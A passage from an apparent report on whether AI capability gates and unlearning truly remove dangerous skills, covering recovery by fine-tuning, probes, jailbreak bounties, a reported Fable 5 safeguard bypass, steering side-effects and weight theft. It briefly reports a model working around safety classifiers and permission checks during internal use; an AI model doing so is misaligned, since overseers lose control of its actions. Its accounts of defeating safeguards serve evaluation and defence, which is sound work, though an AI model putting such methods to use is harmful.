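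Better questions don't solve the underlying problem, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small, 100-million-parameter language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the difference was close to zero and the bilingual model seemed, judging by its outputs, to have forgotten Korean.

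Next they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model, which had never seen it. A third network, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same English-only predictions, learned Korean at about the English-only model's pace. The researchers found the same pattern with multiplication and division in place of Korean. So two models can behave almost identically on the target material while one of them still has most of what it needs to recover the skill.

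### What a probe can still read

If a model answers at chance but a probe (a classifier trained on the model's activations) can identify the right answer, the model has computed the answer and something has kept it out of the output.

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, turn this comparison into a definition. Let c be a setting of the controls on a model, and let α be the score from guessing in some domain, such as biology questions. Write A(c) for the model's accuracy under that setting, and P(c) for the best accuracy that any probe from a chosen class reaches by reading the activations. Then there are two kinds of separation between the model and the domain:

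Behavioural separation: A(c) ≤ α + ε

Representational separation: P(c) ≤ α + δ

The masking gap is the smallest δ for which the second line holds minus the smallest ε for which the first holds. When both accuracies are above chance, this equals P(c) − A(c). In an invented example, guessing scores 25 percent and a restricted model scores 27. If a probe reaches 60, the gap is 33 points, and the restriction mostly conceals answers that the model still computes. If the probe reaches 28, the gap is one point. Representational separation is the stricter condition because a low P(c) guarantees a low A(c), but not the reverse, as long as the class of probes includes the model's own way of reading out an answer.

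Vanagas and colleagues call a mechanism a "gate" if it removes the capability and a "filter" if it only withholds the output. Both are gates in the broader sense, since neither changes the stored weights. A gate in the paper's sense removes the capability only from the activations, and only while the restriction is on.

The researchers' own mechanism gives each user a different level of access to one set of weights. They rewrote 84 of the weight matrices in Qwen3-1.7B so that an operator can switch off part of each matrix using a control with ten levels. Setting every control to its highest level restores the full adapted model. They then searched for settings that lowered the score in one WMDP domain without doing much harm elsewhere. Before starting, they split each test in two. They searched on one half and looked at the other only once, at the end.

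For comparison, they also built a case of pure concealment, in which the full model computes its answer as usual and the system then shuffles the scores of the four answer letters. The table gives each masking gap as a share of the gap in that case.

| Domain | Gap on the search half | Gap on the held-out half | Held-out fall in accuracy, in points | Held-out margin over guessing beforehand, in points |
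| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 11% | 13% | 3.8 | 40.1 |
| Chemistry | 53% | 7% | 5.3 | 22.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 15% | −5% | −1.0 | 16.6 |

Vanagas and colleagues decided in advance to treat a large held-out gap as a sign of masking. None of the three domains showed one, so all three still looked like removal, and they conclude that their settings remove more than they mask.

The evidence on whether suppression hides a capability or removes it is limited. In cybersecurity, accuracy on the held-out half rose slightly, so there was no loss to explain. In chemistry, the probe was too weak to settle the matter, since it reached only 34.3 percent even on the unrestricted model, which itself scored 47.8 percent. In biology, the restricted model lost less than a tenth of its margin over guessing and still answered about 61 percent of the questions correctly. A small gap after such a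 small drop is weak evidence about a restriction strong enough to matter. The researchers could also still recover the knowledge with probes after every restricted block, up to the last layer. They repeated the search on a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, but ran no probes on it.

They also tried to detect masking from outputs alone, which would have helped outsiders without access to activations. They expected a skill that was only masked to partly reappear when an operator combined two restrictions. On the search half, the size of the gap strongly predicted this reappearance, with a correlation of 0.88. On the held-out half, the correlation was −0.39, too weak to distinguish from zero across thirteen settings, and the researchers reported that the detector had failed.

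Vanagas and colleagues say that the restrictions don't withstand changes to the weights, and they limit their claims to people who can only query the model. So even if the masking gap were zero, anyone who can retrain the model could recover the capability.

More generally, a probe reads only what the model computed for a particular input, so it misses information in the weights that the input didn't activate. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes on RMU-edited models get low accuracy even though jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. Low probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. High accuracy is good evidence that the knowledge is present, provided the same probe fails when the labels are shuffled, which rules out memorisation.

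### What further training brings back

Retraining changes the weights directly, so it can bring out information that no prompt or probe has reached. But if an evaluator trains an edited model on virology and the model then answers virology questions, it may have recovered the answers or learned them from the retraining.

Deeb and Roger designed a test around this problem. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If an edit has truly removed the answer (1948), the edited weights would have come out no different, apart from random variation, had the answer been 1949. In symbols, with θ for the original weights, U for the edit and Y for the answer, removal means

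I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute how much information an edit leaves in a real model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect facts, such as the years of unrelated events, where knowing one doesn't help anyone guess another, and apply the edit to all of them. They then retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts, 628 in each dataset, and test it on the remaining 157. The retraining can't have taught the model those 157 facts, so any it gets right were still in the weights after the edit.

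Deeb and Roger gave edited and unedited models the same retraining, and on knowledge from the original training, the edited models reached at least 88 percent of the unedited model's accuracy. This held for all three methods they tried, mainly on Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, as long as the edit had lowered the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5 percent. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on unrelated material fell to 25 percent, retraining still recovered much of the target knowledge. They also retrained the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that its developers had released and recovered most of the lost accuracy, so in that model at least, the edit had hidden far more knowledge than it had removed.

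In an experiment with the opposite result, the researchers taught a model invented birthdays and then edited them out. After retraining, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 percent. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored close to that, up to 31.2 percent, after the same retraining. Knowledge from a late, brief round of training may be easier to erase, so tests that plant a fact and then delete it can make a method look more effective than it is.

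Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, widened the comparison to eight unlearning methods. They saved eight versions from each method and added one public model, for a total of 65 variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with suppressed biology knowledge. They then ran five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the activations or weights. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and a fluency score for some of the best versions.

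| Version | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Fluency (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, had the best overall balance of forgetting and usefulness. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have concluded that it had removed the knowledge. Fine-tuning attacks of at most 16 steps and 128 examples brought nearly all of it back. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. So few examples could hardly teach a model the answers to a benchmark of over a thousand questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must already have been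 in the model. TAR resisted the attacks, but it had left the model barely able to write.

Che and colleagues recommend tampering with models to evaluate them, even when the weights will stay private. In 64 of 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that most of the team hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it in 60 of the 65. A developer could therefore use the results of a short round of fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might extract, although the evidence comes from variants of one base model.

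Newer unlearning methods have not clearly done better. In November 2026, Proud and Fram looked for an edit that removes a capability, withstands attempts to restore it and leaves related skills intact. No edit they tested did all three. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous capabilities, including geography, film directors and programming in Perl, on models with between 67 million and 8 billion parameters.

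Perl is the most informative case because it is a skill rather than a list of facts. The researchers graded Qwen3-8B by running the programs it wrote. When they edited all 36 layers, the share of problems it solved declined slowly and then fell from 45.5 to 11.4 percent within six training steps, so there was hardly a point at which to stop. When they tried to stop such runs in time, three out of five damaged the model's skill in Bash before its Perl skill had fallen far enough. When they edited only one layer, all five runs cut the Perl score by about half or more while keeping other skills within limits, but training on eight examples restored at least half of the loss in every run.

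Proud and Fram also tried four methods that locate a piece of knowledge in the network and then delete it. None clearly beat untargeted edits, though some of the tests were inconclusive. They did not run recovery attacks on two of the methods. One had already failed on the facts used to tune it, and for the other, the available attacks were too weak for a failed attempt to be informative. Their results are evidence against the methods they chose, at the sizes they tried, but do not rule out a better edit.

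### What resists recovery better

Approaches that keep knowledge out of the weights, or out of a known part of them, have worked better. The most direct is to filter the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some without documents that touched on dual-use biology. Their stronger filter removed 8 to 9 percent of documents, and filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training. Scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

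O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of biology text, over about 10,000 steps. The models' biology scores stayed low, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left their scores unchanged, but it soon made representation rerouting, which O'Brien and colleagues call circuit breaking, stop working.

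Overcoming this resistance costs relatively little money. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics cards, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more for very little. They expect data to be the main obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to build, and an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble good training text on genuinely dangerous material. But nobody has measured how the effort put into such a dataset affects the skill it restores.

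Filtering training data can keep a model from learning certain facts, but the model keeps the general reading skill it needs to use those facts when they are in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with text in the prompt. How much this matters depends on how easy the facts are to find, because someone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model.

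Distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one, can produce a similar result after training. Lee and colleagues first suppress the skill by ordinary unlearning, then train a network with random weights to imitate the suppressed model. The new network copies that model's behaviour but not any capability that remains hidden in its weights. In some of their tests, the new network relearned the skill almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. It also copies any of the skill that the suppressed model still shows, so the method works less well when the initial suppression is poor.

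Since this means training a whole new model, they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the suppressed model's weights θ by mixing in random noise N,

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

and then repairs the damaged network by having it imitate the suppressed model. A larger α destroys more of the old weights and costs more to repair, while β sets the scale of the noise. With both at 1, nothing of the original is left. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as hard to reverse as perfect filtering and used 60 to 80 percent of the computing for a full retraining. The language and arithmetic tasks were far from hazardous, though UNDO also improved resistance on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues note that this work went no further than models of 500 million parameters and attacks of 500 steps.

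Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, train the model on the unwanted material but confine what it learns to a small part of the network. Text labelled as biology can change only that part. After training, they set that part's weights to zero. Biology text that the labels miss also tends to change the reserved part, so the method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. In a test on English and Spanish stories, the rest of the network learned about as much from 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as it normally would from one million.

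Shilov and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia, the largest with 254 million parameters, and used biology as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology. After the deletion, the largest model needed 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds of that amount, to match a model trained on all the data. A model edited with RMU needed only 13 million, about a tenth. Models trained on filtered data needed 85 or 92 million, depending on how strict the filter was. Shilov and colleagues call the work a proof of concept because the models were too small to score meaningfully on WMDP. The method also slowed training by around 6 percent.

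All of these approaches except distillation require the developer to plan before training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues try to move knowledge into a removable part of a finished model. They use mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many small sub-networks, or experts. Their method, REX, adds eight new experts to each layer and trains hazardous material into those and ordinary material into the rest. It then removes the new experts and cleans up what remains with a light round of RMU.

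Jin and colleagues tested REX on much larger models than the other studies used, including Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters and Gemma 4 with 26 billion. On Qwen3.5, REX lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2 to 32.4 percent, and putting the removed experts back raised it to 80.8. A developer could therefore release the version without those experts and keep the full version for vetted users. After further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary text, the version without the experts scored 42.8 percent, while a version edited with RMU alone rose from 44.1 to 78.3.

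That comparison is biased in REX's favour as a defence. Jin and colleagues did the further training with the removable experts in place and cut them out afterwards, which could also have removed any hazardous knowledge that the training strengthened. The rival models had no comparable way to lose that knowledge. The test shows that a developer can keep improving a model without much of the hazardous knowledge returning, but it doesn't show what an outsider could restore by training the released version, especially on hazardous text. On another model, Intern-S2, cutting out the experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4 to 64.3 percent. The RMU clean-up then lowered it to 29.6 percent, and retraining has repeatedly undone edits of that kind.

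| Approach | Size of models | What the researchers suppressed | Result of further training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering, O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | WMDP biology | Scores stayed low through 10,000 steps on biology text |
| Distillation, Lee and colleagues | Up to 500 million | Korean, arithmetic, WMDP | In the best cases, about as slow to relearn as a model that never had the skill |
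| Localisation, Shilov and colleagues | 64 and 254 million | Spanish, Wikipedia biology | 92 million tokens to recover, against 13 million after RMU |
| Removable experts, Jin and colleagues | Up to 35 billion, where the name states a size | WMDP biology and cybersecurity | Low after ordinary training with the experts in place; no attack on the released version |

None of these studies suppressed a real weapons capability. WMDP comes closest, but the answers to its questions are fairly harmless in themselves, and a multiple-choice score is weak evidence of whether a model could guide someone through months of laboratory work.

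### Counting a capability after a recovery test

Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia figures suggest a way to measure how far an edit removed a skill. The measure is the training needed to restore the skill to the edited model, divided by the training needed to teach it to a similar model that never had it. With the strictly filtered model as the comparison, the ratio is 13/92, or about 0.14, for RMU and 1 for localisation. A ratio near zero means that the edit mostly hid the skill. A ratio near one means that the edit removed the skill as fully as can be expected, because the edited model gives an attacker no detectable head start over a model that never learned it.

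Nobody is likely to train a second frontier model just to supply the denominator of that fraction. Evaluators can do without it when a capability returns after very little training, since eight examples, for instance, are too few to teach a model Perl. They can use Deeb and Roger's split for facts, but not for skills such as coding, because practice on some problems helps with all the others. Evaluators of large models can therefore often show that a capability is hidden, but will struggle to show that it has been removed.

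The comparison model matters most when the recovery method can add knowledge. In one experiment, Proud and Fram reset the part of a small model that represents certain names, which lowered its recall of facts about them to 6 percent. Transplanting the same part from another model raised recall to as much as 82 percent. The same transplant also raised recall from 3 to 60 percent in a model trained without those names, so most of the apparent recovery could have come from the donor model rather than from facts the reset model still held.

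A failed recovery attempt is even harder to interpret. The attack may have been too weak. Proud and Fram left one set of edits untested for this reason, after their method had failed to undo half of an ordinary RMU edit. The model may also resist because the edit has damaged its ability to learn anything, as may have happened with TAR. In another of Proud and Fram's models, random edits also resisted recovery, so resistance there didn't show that the researchers had found the right place to edit. A quick check is to train the edited model on some unrelated invented facts and see whether it learns them.

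Numerical precision can also distort a test. Developers usually train models at higher precision than they release them in, and rounding can erase small changes to the weights. In Proud and Fram's gentlest attack on a Perl edit, rounding erased 82 percent of the recovered skill, though with only 75 test problems the true share could be much lower or higher. Somewhat stronger attacks kept almost all of their gains, so rounding doesn't prevent recovery, but an evaluator who tried only the gentlest attack could have wrongly reported that the skill had been removed.

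Passing all these checks wouldn't prove that the capability is absent. Zero mutual information would mean that no possible way of using the weights could recover the information, but a test covers only the ways someone tried. Deeb and Roger note that their own method could fail if an edit hid each fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on some facts then wouldn't uncover the others. O'Brien and colleagues likewise treat their attacks as a lower bound on what a better attacker could extract.

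OpenAI's framework lists both unlearning and data filtering as safeguards, but this evidence suggests that evaluators should count them differently. An unlearned capability should count as present, like a gated one, unless the developer has tried seriously to recover it and failed. Evaluators should compare the capability threshold with the score after the recovery attempt, which for Che and colleagues' rerouted Llama model would be 66 percent rather than 26. A filtered model can count as lacking the knowledge up to the budget that testers spent, in line with the view that a capability is present or absent only for a given attacker and budget. For O'Brien and colleagues' models, testers spent 34 hours of graphics-card time and used a dataset that someone else had already paid for.

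## Who can get past the gate with closed and open weights

Eight training examples can restore a skill that an edit suppressed, but only for someone who can train the model. People have different levels of access to the same weights, so a gate that stops one person may not affect another. The table lists actors roughly from least to most access, and its last column gives the score an evaluator should compare with the capability threshold for each actor.

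| Actor | Does the gate still stand? | What has to fail | Relevant score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous user | Yes | The detectors, often enough to be useful | Gated score under attack |
| Customer with fine-tuning access | Partly | Screening of the training data, and the detectors around the tuned model | Score after fine-tuning, with the remaining gates on |
| Vetted user | Only in areas the developer hasn't unlocked | The vetting, or the user's own security | Ungated in the unlocked areas, gated elsewhere |
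| Employee | Depends on the job | Internal access controls and monitoring | Ungated, sometimes from a helpful-only model |
| Thief of the weights | No | The security around the weights | Ungated, at the thief's budget |
| Anyone, once the weights are public | No | Nothing | Ungated, at the budget of the best-funded team that shares its work |

### Anonymous users and deployed detectors

An anonymous user faces every safeguard the developer has installed, so getting past the gate depends on how long the detectors resist attack. Anthropic calls its main detectors constitutional classifiers because it trains them on synthetic conversations that follow a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. The first design, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer.

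In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a system of that kind and several successors built at Anthropic. They offered bounties for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most dangerous questions in a field. Testers had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

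| System | Queries sent by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme |

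High-risk vulnerabilities turned up half as often per query when a single classifier could see both sides of the conversation. That drop could have been luck, because there were only two in 226,000 queries, compared with the four or so expected at the older system's rate. But the two-stage system had almost the same rate as the single classifier over more than twice as many queries, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

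The last system in the paper, meant for production, replaces the lightweight first classifier with a probe on the model's activations. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on it without finding an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail. However, bounty hunters had also failed to find such an attack on the two-stage system, and experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and substantial effort. A failed bounty is therefore weaker evidence that a system can resist a well-equipped attacker than that it can resist an ordinary one.

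Developers are also more likely to loosen a gate that annoys customers or uses a lot of computing, which makes it less robust. The original classifiers refused 0.38 percent of production traffic and increased computing use by 23 percent. In a trial on real traffic, the production version flagged 0.05 percent, and it uses less than a fortieth as much computing as the single classifier in the second row.

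An attacker who gets past a detector doesn't always get the model's full capability. Cunningham and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, while applying two attacks that had worked against the older classifiers. Accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one attack and 49 percent with the other. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the first attack removed most of the model's ability above chance and the second removed about half. An evaluator who finds a jailbreak should therefore rerun the capability test through it, since the result may be well below the ungated score. But the gap between the two attacks suggests, as the researchers warn, that someone could find a third that lowers accuracy less.

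Results from outside Anthropic are less favourable to gates. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also found that some safeguards were improving fast. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, although AISI limits this trend to certain models and kinds of request. According to the trade magazine Computer Weekly, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

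The $10,000 budget in the earlier example would easily cover several hours of an expert's time, but not 1,700 hours. For an attacker with that budget, a gate that takes several hours to get past gives little reason to count a capability as absent, while one that takes 1,700 hours gives a fairly good reason until somebody publishes a method that works.

### Fable under attack

Fable 5, launched in June 2026, was the first model with Mythos-level skills that Anthropic offered to the general public. Over 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing produced no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic disclosed that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. The company thinks nobody can completely prevent such jailbreaks. It aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can detect an attack before anyone uses it at scale, and it keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to find attacks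 spread across many requests. So an anonymous user who gets past the detectors must also avoid a later investigation, and a short laboratory test won't measure whether they can.

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

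Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed no capability unique to the model, because many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

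Anthropic's own tests support its view that the bypass was minor, though the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But it compared models on the same tasks as in the report, which is better evidence than similar scores on benchmarks. Anthropic changed the gate within three weeks of the launch, so any score measured with the earlier gate was then out of date.

Outside testers at Trajectory Labs then attacked the next version, Fable 5.1. They spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests on tasks that involved reproducing exploits for publicly known flaws. Fable never produced a complete working exploit alone, but in four sessions the testers obtained one by combining material Fable was allowed to provide with the work of a second, weaker model. Anthropic says the second model supplied the critical steps each time, and it expects that weaker models could do about as well without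 Fable's help.

That expectation may be right, but it needs a separate test in which the same people attempt the same tasks without Fable. An attacker can use several companies' models, while a detector monitors only one company's traffic. The relevant score for an anonymous user is therefore how much the gated model adds to what the person can do with everything else available.

Two other testers had less success. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts against Fable 5.1 and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use. It produced no working exploits in a separate set of 24 coding scenarios.

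### Steering outside the conditions it was tuned for

Steering changes the model's computation and can unintentionally affect its safeguards. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé steered models to reduce over-refusal, a different purpose from GUARD-IT's. A model over-refuses when it declines a harmless request, such as a question about making a prop knife for a play, because the request resembles a harmful one.

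The researchers applied five steering methods to four models with up to eight billion parameters, and tuned each method so that the model would still refuse really harmful requests. They measured safety first with plain harmful requests, then with the same requests preceded by jailbreak prompts. A score of 1 means that a separate classifier judged none of the answers harmful.

| Model | Safety on plain requests | Change with steering | Safety against jailbreaks | Change with steering |
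| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama, 3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma, 2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

Safety against jailbreaks fell in all twenty combinations of model and method, while safety on plain requests barely changed in most of them and rose slightly with Gemma. Someone who tested the steered 8B Llama model only on plain requests could have concluded that steering was safe, even though one method had cut the model's resistance to jailbreaks by more than half.

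Goyal and Daumé steered towards compliance, so their result doesn't show that steering meant to suppress a skill would weaken a model in the same way. GUARD-IT steers only when its gate fires, which limits any side effects to queries that resemble the suppressed topics, but a failure would matter most on those queries. Steering that suppresses answers about viruses might also weaken the refusals that would have stopped a jailbroken request for them. An operator who adds a steering gate to a model with other safeguards should attack the combined safeguards rather than assume that each works as well as it did alone.

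### Customers who can fine-tune

When a customer has fine-tuning access, the developer keeps the weights. It trains a private copy of the model on the customer's data and runs that copy on its own machines, so it can still put detectors around it. Refusal training is much less secure, since fine-tuning on even harmless data can undo most of it.

Whether a detector still works after fine-tuning depends on its input. A classifier that takes only text can classify the tuned model's answers much as before. A probe is more fragile, because the developer trained it on the original model's activations, and fine-tuning can change how those activations represent a topic. In a system like the production version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the probe determines which exchanges reach the stronger classifier, so a dangerous exchange that the probe missed would never be examined further. GUARD-IT's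 text-based trigger would still fire, but its stored vectors might no longer point away from the intended material.

A developer can retrain the probe for each tuned model or go back to a text classifier as the first stage, which is expensive. The two-stage system without a probe cost about eight times as much to run as the version with probes, and its first stage accounted for about 77 percent of that cost.

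A customer with fine-tuning access can get past the gate only if both the screening of the training data and the detectors around the tuned model fail. Evaluators can get the relevant score by fine-tuning a copy through the same service, with the same screening, and then attacking it with the remaining gates on. Tests of the standard product or the bare weights are weak evidence of what this customer could do.

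### One set of weights behind several gates

Trusted-access programmes give different people different gates on one model. Fable and Mythos, for example, share their weights, but their users face more than two sets of safeguards. When Anthropic launched version 5, it gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers access to Mythos without its cyber safeguards. It also planned a programme for biologists, who would get the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards still in place. By version 5.1, every customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan could use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1. It scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for human review, so those customers get some of the ungated capability, but only through a product with a narrow purpose.

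Developers vet people because a detector often can't tell from a request whether it is for defence or attack. Security firms break into their clients' systems to find weaknesses, and this work looks the same as a real intrusion except for who is doing it and with whose permission. Anthropic therefore expects Fable 5 to block exploit development and penetration testing for everyone until the company has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate.

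For a vetted user, the detector is off in the unlocked area, so the ungated score is the relevant one there. In one test, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, running without the browser's full defences, into working exploits in 245 of 250 trials. For the purpose of assessing risk, a cyber defender with that access has the capability.

The developer still has some control over approved users, since it can log what they do and withdraw access. But a criminal might get past the vetting by posing as a security firm, or get past a real firm's security by stealing its login. The protection therefore depends on the identity checks and on the approved organisation with the weakest security, and red teaming Fable's classifiers tests neither.

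### Employees and thieves

Some employees need versions without safeguards to test for dangerous capabilities. Outside evaluators can need them too, and Anthropic gives its external testers versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. For a researcher with a helpful-only model and the company's own tools, the relevant score may be higher than any the developer has published, because refusals can lower scores even in ungated tests.

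Access controls and monitoring have to provide the protection that the public product's gate can't. After its preliminary findings about Astra in August, OpenAI announced isolated testing environments, restrictions on network and tool access, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. It paused internal work with the model that didn't yet meet these requirements, and said it would recommend security controls to outside partners running higher-risk tests. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how well these measures withstand a determined insider, which is understandable for security reasons but means that outsiders can't judge them.

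The model can also get around internal controls by itself. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored during internal use, apparently to finish the user's task. Monitoring aimed only at dishonest employees would miss an honest employee's agent disabling a check.

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't run the developer's external gate, so they don't have to defeat it. Refusal training comes with the weights, but removing it is inexpensive. The relevant score is therefore close to the ungated score, limited by the thief's hardware, skill and money.

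Of RAND's five security levels, level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 2 professionals who make a moderate effort, level 3 criminal syndicates, and level 4 standard state operations. Level 5 can probably stop most of the top-priority operations of leading state hacking groups. A company at level 3 has good grounds for treating the ungated skill as out of reach for a criminal gang without inside help from a state, but much weaker grounds if a leading state wants the weights.

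The levels don't quantify "probably", and they describe defences at a single point in time, although a theft is permanent. If the thief publishes the files, the last row of the table applies to everyone.

Somebody can also copy a model's skills without stealing anything, by training another model on its answers. Fable's classifiers check for this distillation and send suspected cases to Opus 4.8. Anthropic worries that others could release the copy without appropriate safeguards. A gate offers some protection here because a model trained on another's outputs learns what those outputs show, which is also why distillation worked against hidden skills in Lee and colleagues' experiments. If Opus 4.8 answers the cyber questions sent to Fable, a copy trained on those answers should learn Opus's cyber skills. But the copy could still acquire much of Fable's general coding ability, which someone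 could later train towards attacks.

### Once the weights are public

A published model is a set of files, and a gate like GUARD-IT is a separate program. The developer can put both in the same download and recommend using them together, but the user decides what to run. Leaving out the gate takes no skill or computing, so it isn't really an attack.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) sorts current practice into five safeguards. Filtering the training data and training the model further afterwards both act on the model itself. Monitoring and access control apply where the developer deploys the model. The fifth, evaluation before release, informs the decision to release and the design of the other safeguards. If the developer publishes the weights, the only safeguards that remain in the published model are data filtering and further training, neither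 of which is a gate.

A developer could write a fixed steering shift into the weights so that users couldn't just leave it out. But the shift would then be a weight edit, and a small amount of further training has undone most weight edits.

Filtering has held up better in language models, but it isn't a guarantee. In October 2026, AISI published an assessment of filtered training data as a safeguard for open-weight protein models, which work with biological sequences instead of ordinary text. AISI found the filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". O'Brien and colleagues got their results by fine-tuning a language model on biology text, so an evaluator can't assume that those results apply to biological models.

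### The worst case for gpt-oss

If users can remove any safeguard, a developer should find out how dangerous the model could become before releasing it. OpenAI tried this with its two gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They then compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

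For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats, let the model browse the web, and trained it on the tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text. Both set-ups did much more than remove refusals, because they gave the model new practice and the kind of tools an attacker would use. The resulting score is therefore nearer to the best that a strong team could get from the weights than to an ordinary ungated score.

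OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a study of whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the High capability threshold for biology and chemistry or for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned versions fell short of High, even though the company had used its own advanced training methods. The fine-tuned model also did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below High in biology and cybersecurity.

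The second question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most biology evaluations, OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but didn't substantially advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

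This is a much better test for an open release than any measurement with gates on. OpenAI's researchers probably had more skill and computing power than most people who would misuse the model, so their failure to reach High is good evidence that those people would fail too. It is weaker evidence about a state laboratory with private data, or about anyone working several years later with better training methods and agent software.

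The comparison with o3 is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If OpenAI didn't try as hard to elicit o3's capabilities as it did with gpt-oss, o3's rating is less certain, and a score below o3's is weaker evidence about the tuned model. Testing the tuned model directly against the threshold avoids this problem.

### If other models are as capable

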